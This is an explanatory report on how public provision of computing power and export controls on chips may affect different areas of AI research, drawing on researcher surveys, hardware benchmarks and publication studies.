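# Computing Power as a Policy Lever: How Public Provision and Export Controls Affect Different Areas of AI Research

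## Compute, research areas and the two policy levers

Compute, short for computing power, means both the number of calculations a project performs and the capacity of the machines that perform them. Since the early 2010s, most AI computation has run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first developed for drawing images and that turned out to suit neural networks, the family of programs behind nearly all current AI. Many governments supply compute to their own researchers free or below cost, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Both policies rest on the assumption that researchers get more done when they have more compute.

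Chips attract policymakers partly because they are easy to govern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes AI development as drawing on data, algorithms and compute, and on skilled people to combine them. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that officials can count and withhold, and very few companies can make the best ones. The ease of governing chips does not show how much a given kind of research depends on them.

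### What researchers use compute for

Developers first pre-train a large language model, adjusting billions of numbers (its parameters) in one very large run until it predicts text well. They then adjust it further in post-training so that it follows instructions or reasons through problems. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. These figures predate the reasoning models of 2025, whose developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from its scores. Developers also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each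 question, which had become widespread by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Most research compute goes to experiments, such as small trial runs, synthetic data and models that are never released, rather than to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the split at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations had gone into training each company's released models, converted that into dollars and divided by total spending on research compute. The final runs came to 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends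 on a rough guess about one family of video models, and without that family it falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the operations performed.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and an estimated two-thirds or more went to training, research and internal use. Across the whole economy, however, Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute goes to inference, for services such as search and translation. A lab that runs short of chips therefore has some choice about what to cut,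 and may protect its research by serving fewer customers. Safety research also needs those chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a frontier lab's compute among customers, research into stronger models and safety research, which all compete for the same supply.

### Total operations and hardware capacity

The two senses of "compute" have different units. FLOP counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps, and so measures a total. FLOP/s measures how many of them a machine can perform each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s: if it runs for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers often budget in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour, and the formula that Denain and Wu use for costs links all three units:

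$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves in practice. Denain and Wu take it to be between 15% and 35% for pre-training. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip (peak 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The run would take 128 years on one chip and just over three weeks on 2,000 chips.

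A project can need many chips at once but relatively few operations. For example, a researcher might want to look inside a language model with 530 billion parameters while it reads a thousand documents of a thousand tokens (word fragments) each. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that running a model of this size takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes, so the researcher needs at least thirteen of them, linked together. Yet reading the documents takes only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, which a single A100 could perform at peak speed in under an hour. A colleague who spends a year on one A100, repeatedly training a small image classifier with different settings, can use up to 10²² FLOP, some nine thousand times as many, without ever needing a second chip. The first researcher is short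 of memory rather than processing speed, but has to get more chips to get more memory.

This difference matters when designing a public programme. A grant of GPU-hours on a single machine suits the colleague but doesn't help the first researcher, who would do better with a shared copy of the large model that many people can query. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built such a service. They reviewed 184 interpretability papers, which study how models work internally, and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test. They suspect that hardware and engineering barriers are part of the reason. That is plausible, though small models are also easier to study, and some of those researchers would have chosen them anyway.

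### Ten research areas

"AI research" covers work with very different needs. The following division is fine enough to show where the two policies could have different effects.

| Area | What researchers do | Where the compute goes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier pre-training | Train the largest general models from scratch | One huge run on thousands of linked chips, and the trial runs before it |
| Post-training | Adjust a trained model so that it follows instructions, reasons or uses tools | Repeated fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning that runs the model many times |
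| Training methods and architecture | Look for better model designs and learning algorithms | Many small comparison runs, with a few large ones to check that a gain holds at scale |
| Inference efficiency and compression | Make trained models cheaper to run | Running and lightly retraining existing models |
| Interpretability and safety testing | Study how models work internally and how they misbehave | Memory to hold the model; many runs for some tests |
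| Datasets and benchmarks | Collect data and write tests | Running a range of models on each test |
| Computer vision | Analyse or generate images and video | Anything from one chip for a classifier to a large cluster for video generation |
| Robotics and reinforcement learning | Teach robots or simulated agents by trial and error | Simulation, mostly; physical robots are often the scarcer resource |
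| AI applied to science | Predict protein structures, weather, new materials | Specialised models, alongside conventional simulation |
| Theory and mathematics | Prove results about learning, or use AI to prove theorems | Next to nothing for work on paper; potentially a great deal when AI models search for proofs |

The areas overlap because some name a stage in a model's development or use and others name a subject. A paper on compressing a video model, for example, belongs to two of them. The people who gather evidence also don't use these categories. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, sorted the researchers they surveyed into vision, language, reinforcement learning, robotics and "other", which puts someone who pre-trains language models in the same category as someone who interprets them. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge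 Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, used software to group about 100,000 conference papers into more than 300 topics. In their data, work on generative models, multimodal models (which combine text with images or sound) and AI agents used the most compute, while compression and interpretability produced many papers with little compute.

Even within one research area, the need for compute depends on the question. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without industrial-scale hardware can study efficient methods and small models, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its largest systems. A safety researcher, for example, might do excellent work on a model that fits on one chip but be unable to check what a frontier lab has announced.

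### When more compute helps

An area is compute-sensitive if its output changes noticeably when its researchers get more or less compute. A binding constraint is the input that currently limits output, so that adding more of the others helps little. The two ideas fit together in a toy example. Imagine a lab where every project takes one researcher a month and 1,000 GPU-hours:

$$\text{projects per month} = \min\left(\text{researchers},\ \frac{\text{GPU-hours per month}}{1000}\right)$$

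With three researchers and 10,000 GPU-hours a month, the lab finishes three projects. Doubling or halving the compute changes nothing, because the number of researchers limits output. But if the allowance drops to 2,000 GPU-hours, compute becomes the limit and the lab finishes only two projects. So a large enough cut reduces this lab's output even though extra compute doesn't raise it, and measuring one response reveals little about the other.

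If the project instead needs a million GPU-hours, the lab can't finish one even after doubling its 10,000 hours. Extra compute can therefore leave a lab's output unchanged either because the lab already has enough or because it has far too little. Someone who sees only that output stayed flat can't tell which.

Real research is less rigid than this. People redesign projects to fit the hardware they have. Compute can also increasingly substitute for researchers, because AI models now do part of the work of AI research, especially the software engineering. A lab that is short of people today may later be able to make up for the shortage with more chips.

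### The two levers

Public provision means that a government buys or rents computing capacity and gives domestic researchers access to it, free or below cost. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have such programmes. Some run their own machines, and others hand out credits for commercial cloud services, which is quicker to set up but, as Sastry and colleagues warn, can strengthen the few companies that dominate that market. The programmes typically give many groups a modest amount each. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the pilot's initial capacity equalled roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the $1.50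 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for the similar H800, renting that many chips for a year would cost between $66 million and $131 million. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

Under export controls, a government bans its companies from selling certain chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing services to buyers in particular countries, or requires a licence for those sales. The US rules target data-centre chips and largely leave out consumer products such as gaming cards. Chinese buyers can still use older or weaker chips, rent machines abroad or buy from smugglers, so in practice the controls raise the price of compute, most of all for those who want a lot of it. For example, after the first controls Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with the H100's peak speed but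 slower connections between chips. Someone training a small model on one chip would barely notice the difference, but it is a serious handicap for a run on thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly.

Public provision and export controls therefore probably affect different areas of research. A few thousand publicly provided GPU-hours could transform the work of a university group that studies compression or benchmarks, but they are far too few for frontier pre-training. Export controls should raise costs for companies that pre-train large models and have little effect on a small vision group.

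A shortage of compute can also stimulate some research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how labs without much compute have reason to gamble on algorithms that would save a lot of it, and cites two techniques from the Chinese lab DeepSeek as examples. But it also notes that testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute. If both points are right, export controls could reduce China's output in pre-training and increase it in inference efficiency, an effect that public provision would not have.

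Governments decide which chips to restrict, but the effect of public compute depends partly on which researchers apply for it. Gelles and colleagues worry that the keenest applicants will be those who already use the most compute, so a programme meant to narrow gaps could widen them. Ideas also cross borders, so a lab behind the frontier can learn what works from publications and rumours and skip many of the experiments a leading lab had to run. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their three companies. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

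### An all-purpose lever?

In 2023 CSET published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that policymakers cannot treat compute as an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress. CSET argued that supplying compute at home and restricting it abroad might promote or constrain some types of research but have less effect on others. Musser (2023), the survey's lead author, argued in an op-ed for The Hill that policy should respond to the whole field, not just to "a few important but anomalous language models".

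Part of the case has not held up. At an event in May 2023, CSET also argued that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. Any slowdown was brief, as the compute that developers use to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. The language models treated as anomalies are now central to the field.

The main claim, that sensitivity to compute differs between research areas, doesn't depend on that forecast. It would be wrong if provision raised output, and restriction lowered it, in more or less every area. The claim may matter little to a government that cares only about frontier models, since a lever that affects frontier pre-training is enough for its purposes, even if benchmark papers continue as before. It matters more to a government that wants to support research in general, or to hold back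 a rival's research in general.

No single kind of evidence covers all ten research areas. The available evidence includes surveys of researchers, publication records, counts of the resources new training methods require, and economic models of how far compute can replace labour. It also includes the records of public programmes, several years of observing China under export controls, and a few natural experiments in which some universities got more compute than others for reasons unrelated to merit.

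## What AI researchers say limits their work

CSET based its "all-purpose lever" conclusion on a 2022 survey that asked AI researchers about their need for compute, data and skilled people. Gelles and colleagues analysed the answers in a paper they presented at the 2024 AAAI conference.

### The CSET survey

The team collected the email addresses of 27,172 people who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while working at a US institution. Most were academics, so the team added 3,894 industry addresses found through LinkedIn profiles. These belonged to people with job titles such as machine learning engineer and to technical staff at 46 AI start-ups. The main survey went out in June 2022, and 410 people completed it while 123 answered part of it. Of the 410, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

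Respondents considered the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings alone don't show what limits research, because respondents scored each factor separately and an input can be essential without being scarce.

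A question about spending comes closer to identifying the binding constraint. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% of respondents would spend the extra money first on people, about a fifth on compute, and a similar share on collecting or cleaning data. The 52% combines two answer options, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, which probably raised the share for people a little.

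The team also asked how often, over the previous two years, respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. Lack of compute was the least common reason for rejecting or abandoning a project, and 43% had never rejected one because of it. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, which led to revisions about as often as a lack of researchers did, though less often than a lack of data.

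These figures are compatible because a researcher who is short of chips can usually train a smaller model or run fewer comparisons, whereas a project with no data or staff doesn't go ahead. A shortage of compute probably weakens more projects than it stops, so a count of rejected projects understates its effect. One respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the cause is a lack of compute.

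The table gives the percentage of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress in AI as a whole over the past decade, or would do so in the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

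Talent does much worse here than in the question about budgets. "More researchers" came last for the next decade, below compute. Perhaps respondents wanted a particular skilled colleague for their own project but didn't think a bigger field would achieve much. Either way, the survey's finding about talent applies to individual projects, not to the field as a whole. The expected decline in compute's importance also looks doubtful for frontier models, since developers have kept scaling up their training runs. But algorithms improved over the same years, and opinions from 2022 don't establish how much each contributed.

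### Academics, companies and heavy users

Academics reported spending much less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. This is partly because academics don't pay to use their university's own machines. Of the academics, 82% used on-premises machines, compared with 52% of industry researchers.

Equal GPU-hours don't mean equal compute, however. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *$100K or 100 Days* that the RTX 3090, a gaming card common in universities, is less than a quarter as fast as the A100, so a thousand hours on it would amount to far less calculation than a thousand on an A100. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may be using slower chips, but they prefer to measure GPU-hours, partly because more people could report them (332, against 261 for cost). Their result rules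 out a large general gap in GPU-hours, but there could still be a large gap in FLOP.

CSET reported that more academics than industry researchers said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But the two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would hold back their contributions in the next decade, and most academics did not name compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

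The amount of compute people already used was a better predictor of worry. Heavy users were more concerned about future access, changed their plans more often for lack of compute, and more often made extra compute their top budget priority. Academics who used the most compute were the most worried. A survey outside AI found similar shortages. MIT News reported in 2023 that 84% of its US respondents lacked the computing power to run essential programs, even though they were researchers with privileged access to national supercomputers.

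Because of this pattern, Gelles and colleagues worry that free compute could widen gaps. People in compute-intensive areas feel the shortage most, so they have the strongest reason to apply for more and know best how to use it. People in other areas have less use for an allocation, and many won't apply. Musser, who presented the results at a CSET webinar in 2023, accepted that wider gaps might be justified if the compute-intensive projects are more valuable.

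The inference is plausible, but part of the same survey is evidence against it. Respondents chose from five things the government might provide. Grant funding got 325 votes, compute 268, data 238, technical staff 148, and guidelines and standards 124. At least half of all respondents chose compute, far more than the fifth who would spend their own extra money on it first. Demand for free compute may therefore reach well beyond heavy users. Whether free compute widens gaps also depends on the size of the allocations, since a modest one matters far more to a light user than to a heavy one.

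Gelles and colleagues think respondents preferred grants because they can spend the money on anything. Some respondents also doubted that government machines would stay up to date. Others expected to need technical help switching to an unfamiliar system, and a grant of GPU-hours doesn't include that help.

### Differences between fields

Respondents could name more than one field, and 151 named computer vision, 143 language, 80 reinforcement learning, 72 robotics and 160 "other". Academics were more likely to work in robotics and reinforcement learning, while a large share of industry respondents worked on language. CSET's public repository breaks these counts down by subfield and employer, and includes the questionnaire and analysis code. The team withheld individual answers because of its university's ethics rules, so outsiders can't recalculate the results for a particular field.

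The groups are also small. Suppose that half of the vision respondents and half of the robotics respondents had rejected a project for lack of compute. The usual margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{151} + \frac{0.25}{72}} \approx 0.14$$

The two fields would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Gelles and colleagues identify language modellers as a group with distinctive needs or preferences, but consider the group too small to support strong conclusions.

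*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey on natural language processing research. It drew 312 responses from members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scientific society, and from people who saw the survey on Twitter. In the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects because they lacked compute, while 36.2% had not had this problem. About a third (34.3%) often or always felt that the community would have valued their work more if they had had more compute.

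Much of the difference from CSET's result comes from the questions. Lee and colleagues asked whether a shortage of compute had got in the way at all, while CSET asked how compute compared with people and data. In both surveys, most researchers report trouble with compute when they consider it on its own (57.4% and 76%), but they usually rank it behind people. Lee and colleagues' respondents were also more self-selected, since their working group had formed to address the cost of language research and people with a grievance had more reason to answer.

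Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than a hundred each and together held 85.6% of the total. Large companies had more on average, but Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between any two types of employer. They attributed the disparity to a few extreme cases, so comparing academia with industry can miss most of it.

Language research had become unusually expensive by then. According to Epoch AI, the largest language and vision models used similar amounts of training compute until 2020, when language models began using far more. Since then, developers have built vision into large general models, so some of the researchers CSET counted under vision in 2022 may now depend on the same expensive systems as language researchers.

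### What academics can run on their own hardware

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. The best-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest data-centre chip in the survey. Few could use cloud services instead, because 85% had no budget for them.

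Sixty-six percent of respondents rated their satisfaction at three or below on a five-point scale, where three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a machine. Forty-one percent said their cluster had no support for running one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can work with.

Between 70% and 80% of the academics surveyed used GPUs for fine-tuning, inference or training small models, and 57% for analysing models. Only 17% had pre-trained models, all with under a billion parameters. Academics at this level of hardware can therefore contribute to post-training, efficiency and interpretability, but are mostly absent from pre-training.

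Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how much pre-training such hardware allows by timing a few training steps for several published models and extrapolating to the full run. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100s with default software settings. Searching for the best settings cut this to 18 days, which the best-equipped respondents could manage but the typical one could not. A version with 160 million parameters would take three days, and one with 6.9 billion would take 170 days.

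This result also complicates the ranking of talent above compute. Eight A100s with default settings would take 21 days to train Pythia-1B, longer than four with good settings. A lab that complains of slow training but lacks the expertise to find those settings might therefore do better to hire an engineer than to buy four more GPUs. Some of CSET's respondents who ranked people first may have been thinking of this kind of help.

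### Safety researchers

There is little direct evidence on how much compute safety researchers need. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, a forum post, invited AI safety researchers to fill in a form about their needs but reported no results. Its writer said that groups outside industry lose many hours to running small servers and dealing with university bureaucracy. One reader replied that Google gives researchers free time on its own AI chips but doesn't cover the related cloud costs. The reader wrote that many people leave more than $50,000 a month of chip time unused because they can't cover cloud costs of less than $500 a month. If that is right, some of these researchers had compute on offer but lacked a small amount of cash, and more free chips would not solve that problem.

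In Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, 30% of practitioners named limits on human feedback as the biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, 24% named evaluation, 22% named gaps in theory, and 15% named compute and other resources. Prolific sells access to people who provide human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in this ranking. The 15% includes only practitioners who put compute and other resources first, and a larger share may find them a problem.

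Other surveys of safety work concern different obstacles. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time as the main barrier to running studies with human participants, followed by funding and then access to participants. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that a shortage of specialists and limited access to advanced models may explain why some topics get little attention, though the experts surveyed did not rate these obstacles. Access to a model is also different from compute, since an outside group with thousands of GPU-hours still can't inspect a model that a company keeps private.

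### Researchers choose projects that fit their hardware

Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita expected researchers to put compute above everything else and were surprised when survey respondents did not. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), they said they think academics without much compute have already settled into subfields and projects that don't need it. One survey respondent described doing this on purpose, adding that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

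Surveys that measure a constraint by asking people how constrained they feel can miss those who have already adapted to it. For example, two students might both want to study how language models learn. One university has a machine with eight A100s, so the student there pre-trains small models. The other has a few gaming cards, so the student there moves into building datasets and does well. Five years later, the second student would truthfully report that compute has not stopped a project in the past two years, which is the same answer someone whose topic never needed compute would give.

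The two cases call for different policies. Free GPU-hours would do nothing for the person whose topic doesn't need them. They might not do much for the second student either, who has five years of expertise in datasets. But they could change which topic the next student at that university chooses. Gelles and Kinoshita accept this, and say that the next group of researchers might well benefit from more compute. Low concern about compute in an area is good evidence that its current researchers can work with what they have, but much weaker evidence that the area would look the same if compute were plentiful.

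The survey is weaker still as a guide to export controls. CSET mainly asked researchers about shortages they had already faced and what they would do with more money, so their answers are of little use in judging how much a cut in compute would hurt. The survey also did not cover researchers in China, so CSET's conclusion about restricting compute abroad was an extrapolation.

### Who answered, and when

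If the team wrote to every address on its lists, 533 answers out of 31,066 is a response rate of 1.7%. At the CSET webinar Musser replied to this criticism that many of the addresses were probably dead, and that the number of answers matters much more than the rate. The first point is fair, though more than nine in ten addresses would have to have been dead for the rate to reach even 20%. The second is only half right. A larger number of answers reduces random error, which here is about four percentage points either way, but it doesn't help if the people who answered differ from those who didn't. That error is

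$$\text{bias} = (1 - r)\,(p_{\text{answered}} - p_{\text{silent}})$$

where *r* is the response rate and the two *p* terms are the shares of each group who would give a particular answer. Suppose that 20% of those who answered would buy compute first, but 40% of those who stayed silent would. The true figure would then be just under 40%, about twice what the survey shows. Nothing suggests that the gap was this large, but the survey can't exclude it.

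Two checks offer limited reassurance. The team gathered 47 further answers through its own networks, and according to CSET they did not change the core results. They could hardly have done so, since the 52% would have risen only to 56% or 57% even if all 47 had put people first. The team also counted university email domains and found that about a third belonged to top-50 universities, with the rest spread across lower ranks. But the count included the domains of people who had only received an invitation, so it mostly describes whom the team approached.

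Few respondents can have worked on frontier models. Only 120 worked in industry, and the published breakdown groups them by company size, which doesn't separate frontier labs from other large firms with AI teams. Spending at the frontier looks very different from the priorities in the survey. OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). High spending on compute doesn't prove that it is the binding constraint, but it is a reason to avoid applying the survey's 52% and one-fifth figures to frontier pre-training.

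The answers also date from several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and demand for chips has grown enormously since then. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that leaders of major AI companies say they are short of compute, and that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. The meaning of "people first" may be changing too, now that AI agents do some of the work of research staff.

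Newer surveys don't fill the gap, because they cover narrower groups or different questions. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), for example, includes a survey of 229 authors in that one area. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), Gabrielle Allen and Michela Taufer still took their figures on academic hardware from Khandelwal and colleagues' 50 respondents and called for new surveys of the research community.

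## What published papers show about computing by research area

Publication records show who published on which subject and when, so they capture some of the movement towards less compute-intensive topics that surveys miss. However, they cover only finished work that a conference accepted.

### Deep learning and who publishes at AI conferences

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. The result surprised most of the field, and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, soon became the dominant method in AI. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) investigated whether the rise of deep learning shifted research towards richer institutions. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten covered AI, and the other 47 covered subjects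 that deep learning had affected much less, such as algorithms and mobile computing.

Ahmed and Wahed used the 47 non-AI conferences to predict how many papers each type of institution would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. The estimated effect is the average gap between actual and predicted numbers from 2012 onwards. They counted papers in two ways. In the first, a paper by Google and Stanford counts in full for both. In the second, its authors share the credit.

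| Type of institution | Change in papers per AI conference per year, full count | Same, with credit shared |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

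When credit is shared, every group of universities outside the top 50 published fewer AI papers than predicted, though a university could fall short of the prediction and still publish more than before. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they ran the analysis on software engineering conferences or with 2009 as the starting year, which supports their view that deep learning caused the shift.

The evidence that compute was the reason is weaker. Deep learning also raised the value of large datasets and of people who knew how to train networks, and technology companies had plenty of both. Ahmed and Wahed compared the paper counts with OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind each year's best-known models. A one-standard-deviation rise in compute was associated with 29 more company papers per conference each year, but only four more from the top 50 universities. But there is only one compute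 estimate per year for all institutions, so anything else that grew quickly after 2012, such as salaries for AI researchers, could produce the same pattern.

They also analysed abstracts from 2012 to 2018 at AAAI, a broad AI conference. Companies used more deep-learning terms, while universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about older methods and computational cost. Either a shortage of GPUs or a shortage of staff who understood deep learning would explain this.

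### The industry–academia compute divide

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at compute. From a dataset of 650 notable machine learning models, they selected the 25% that used the most training compute in each period. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone built about 81%. More recently, the United Nations University reported that over 90% of notable models in 2025 came from industry, though that figure covers models of every size.

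Public supercomputers did not close the gap in compute between academia and industry. The largest language model that an academic-led team had trained was ProtT5-XXL, which works on protein sequences. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, but had less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest industry model.

The gap is narrower for ordinary papers. In 2021, teams with an industry author at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams. Most industry teams were within the academic range, but around 30% had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

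Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". When these words became 10% more common in a subfield, the share of its papers written by academics alone fell by 1.73%. The fall was larger in natural language processing (2.43%) and language modelling (2.76%).

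Word counts are a crude measure because the list includes "size", "memory" and "costs", which appear in plenty of papers that need little hardware. The result held up, however, when Besiroglu and colleagues varied the list. Academic-only papers can also decline without academics leaving the subject, because a university team that adds an industry co-author drops out of the count. Ahmed and Wahed found that this happened often. After 2012, papers written jointly by companies and universities rose by about 41 per AI conference per year, compared with eight for papers by companies alone. The top 50 universities took part in 26 of the additional joint papers, and universities ranked 301–500 in only four. Some academics therefore kept working on compute-heavy topics by using a company's computers, but few were at lower-ranked universities.

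### Using open-weight models instead of pre-training

Academics without a corporate partner can download a model that a company has already trained. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and researchers soon used it so widely that the study of its behaviour became known as "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues searched NeurIPS papers and found that the number studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

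The practice has since become normal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt. It finds that researchers used Meta's open-weight LLaMA models most, followed by OpenAI's GPT models, which are available through a paid service.

Researchers can answer many questions with a downloaded model instead of training their own. A finished model is enough to test whether it gives worse answers in Swahili than in English, but finding out whether that gap comes from the training data requires training several versions on different data, which again takes the computing power needed for pre-training. Companies also influence what outsiders study by deciding which models to release. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of the university's 2026 AI Index, notes that frontier labs have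 stopped reporting how many parameters their models have, which makes it harder still to tell how far findings about open-weight models apply to the leading ones.

### How many GPUs papers report

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* is the most detailed record of the hardware used for different types of work. Yuexing Hao and co-workers collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight machine learning and language conferences between 2022 and 2024. They identified 5,889 papers on foundation models by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model". The share of accepted papers on foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The team added about 600 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight conferences, then used the language model GPT-4o mini to classify each paper and extract details of the hardware used.

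Of the papers, 13.3% concerned pre-training, 36.1% post-training and 48.7% inference. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used very many. Pre-training papers reported more GPUs than the rest, which was the only statistically significant difference the team found between types of work. Reported numbers were broadly similar between academic and industry papers, across subject areas, and between papers on algorithms and papers on benchmarks.

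In the team's survey of authors, the median project lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long would use just under 12,000 GPU-hours, and a real project would use less. A modest public allocation could therefore cover a typical paper on post-training or inference.

The lack of other differences is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 16.5% of papers gave the number of GPUs used. Language papers made up 86.4% of the collection and computer vision papers 5.7%, or about 370. If vision papers reported GPU numbers at the average rate, the vision figures come from about 60 papers, and only a very large difference would show up reliably.

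### Missing and misleading hardware figures

Part of this gap exists because the software missed numbers that were in the papers. Among 312 papers whose authors had answered the survey, human readers found the number of GPUs in 172, but GPT-4o mini found it in only 116. The authors supplied a number for 288, so many papers do omit it.

Published figures are also often wrong. The team could compare the published number of GPUs with the author's account for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper listed, and in 15% the author had used fewer. Some authors explained that they had left out experiments that never reached the final version. Published numbers therefore probably understate what a project needed.

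Conferences have begun to ask authors to report more about their computing. CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, required a compute reporting form with 2026 submissions and did not show the answers to reviewers. Authors had to describe their hardware, but the section on how much compute they had used was optional.

### Hardware, citations and awards

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied whether papers that used more hardware have more influence. They analysed 13,921 papers from the main language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) between 2020 and 2025. The team used a language model to extract the hardware details and checked its output against 400 hand-labelled papers. Overall, 38.5% of papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

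Their measure is the largest set-up that a paper reports:

$$\text{capacity} = \max\left(\text{number of GPUs} \times \text{peak FLOP/s of each}\right)$$

A paper that used eight A100s for an afternoon gets the same score as one that used them for six months. The team checked 240 papers by hand for signs of how much computing each used, such as running times, and found them in only 38%.

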